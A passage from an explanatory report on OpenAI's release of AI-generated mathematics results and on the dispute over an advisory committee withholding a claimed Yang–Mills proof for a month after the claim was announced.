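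OpenAI did not follow the group's more basic recommendation that AI companies not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. The group had warned that such testing could let the companies get ahead of everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central point of the advice and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics. The advisers therefore improved the presentation of the results but did not change the decision to produce them. They also stressed that their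 involvement did not validate the manuscripts.

### The dispute over withholding the Yang–Mills proof

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes how OpenAI tried three ways of releasing its next results on 26 October. The company simply published the mathematics. It published the computer science and asked a group of experts to write explanations. It left the release of the Yang–Mills work to the committee chaired by David Gross. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for any of the results and asked the expert groups to make sure that earlier researchers received credit for their work.

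The committee kept the Yang–Mills material private while it checked the claim. It published the Lean code on 10 November, when it declared itself satisfied with the existence proof, but held back the written argument until 25 November.

In the statement that accompanied the full release, Douglas and colleagues defend the delay. They thought they had a duty to check the claim before distributing it, because it was important and they had not asked for it. The check also revealed the weak theorem and the missing credits. They conclude that a group like theirs should hold such material for "a short, fixed period", then release it with an account of what it establishes. They compare this with arXiv, the online archive of scientific papers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days.

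Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October criticised such secrecy, which they thought made needless errors more likely and risked "creating an illusion of progress". AGMAI called for immediate release. Woit adds in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the secrecy had become pointless. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive written versions of the proof from it.

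The comparison with arXiv fails in one important respect, because arXiv's moderators do not announce a paper's conclusions while they hold the paper, whereas OpenAI had published its claim on 26 October. For a month, people could read that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory but could not examine the full argument. Woit had to wait at least two weeks for the Lean code before he could object that the proof was of a kind the prize rules exclude. The committee did not write OpenAI's announcement, but it protected the announcement from criticism by withholding the proof.

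Douglas and colleagues now accept that a group should not set its own policy on delay, and they want physicists to decide it through a professional society. In the meantime they are releasing everything as it arrives, labeling it as unassessed and listing any known problems.

A check before release is reasonable if the company also delays its announcement. Experts can then correct the claim before the public hears it, and nobody has to take it on trust. But other researchers may spend the weeks of delay on a problem that someone has already solved. If the company wants to announce at once, it should publish the evidence with the announcement and state which parts nobody has checked.

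Experts would take far too long to fully check a collection of 722 manuscripts before release. OpenAI could instead formalise the proofs first and pay outside mathematicians to check the statements and credits, much as makers of medical devices pay for the trials that regulators require.
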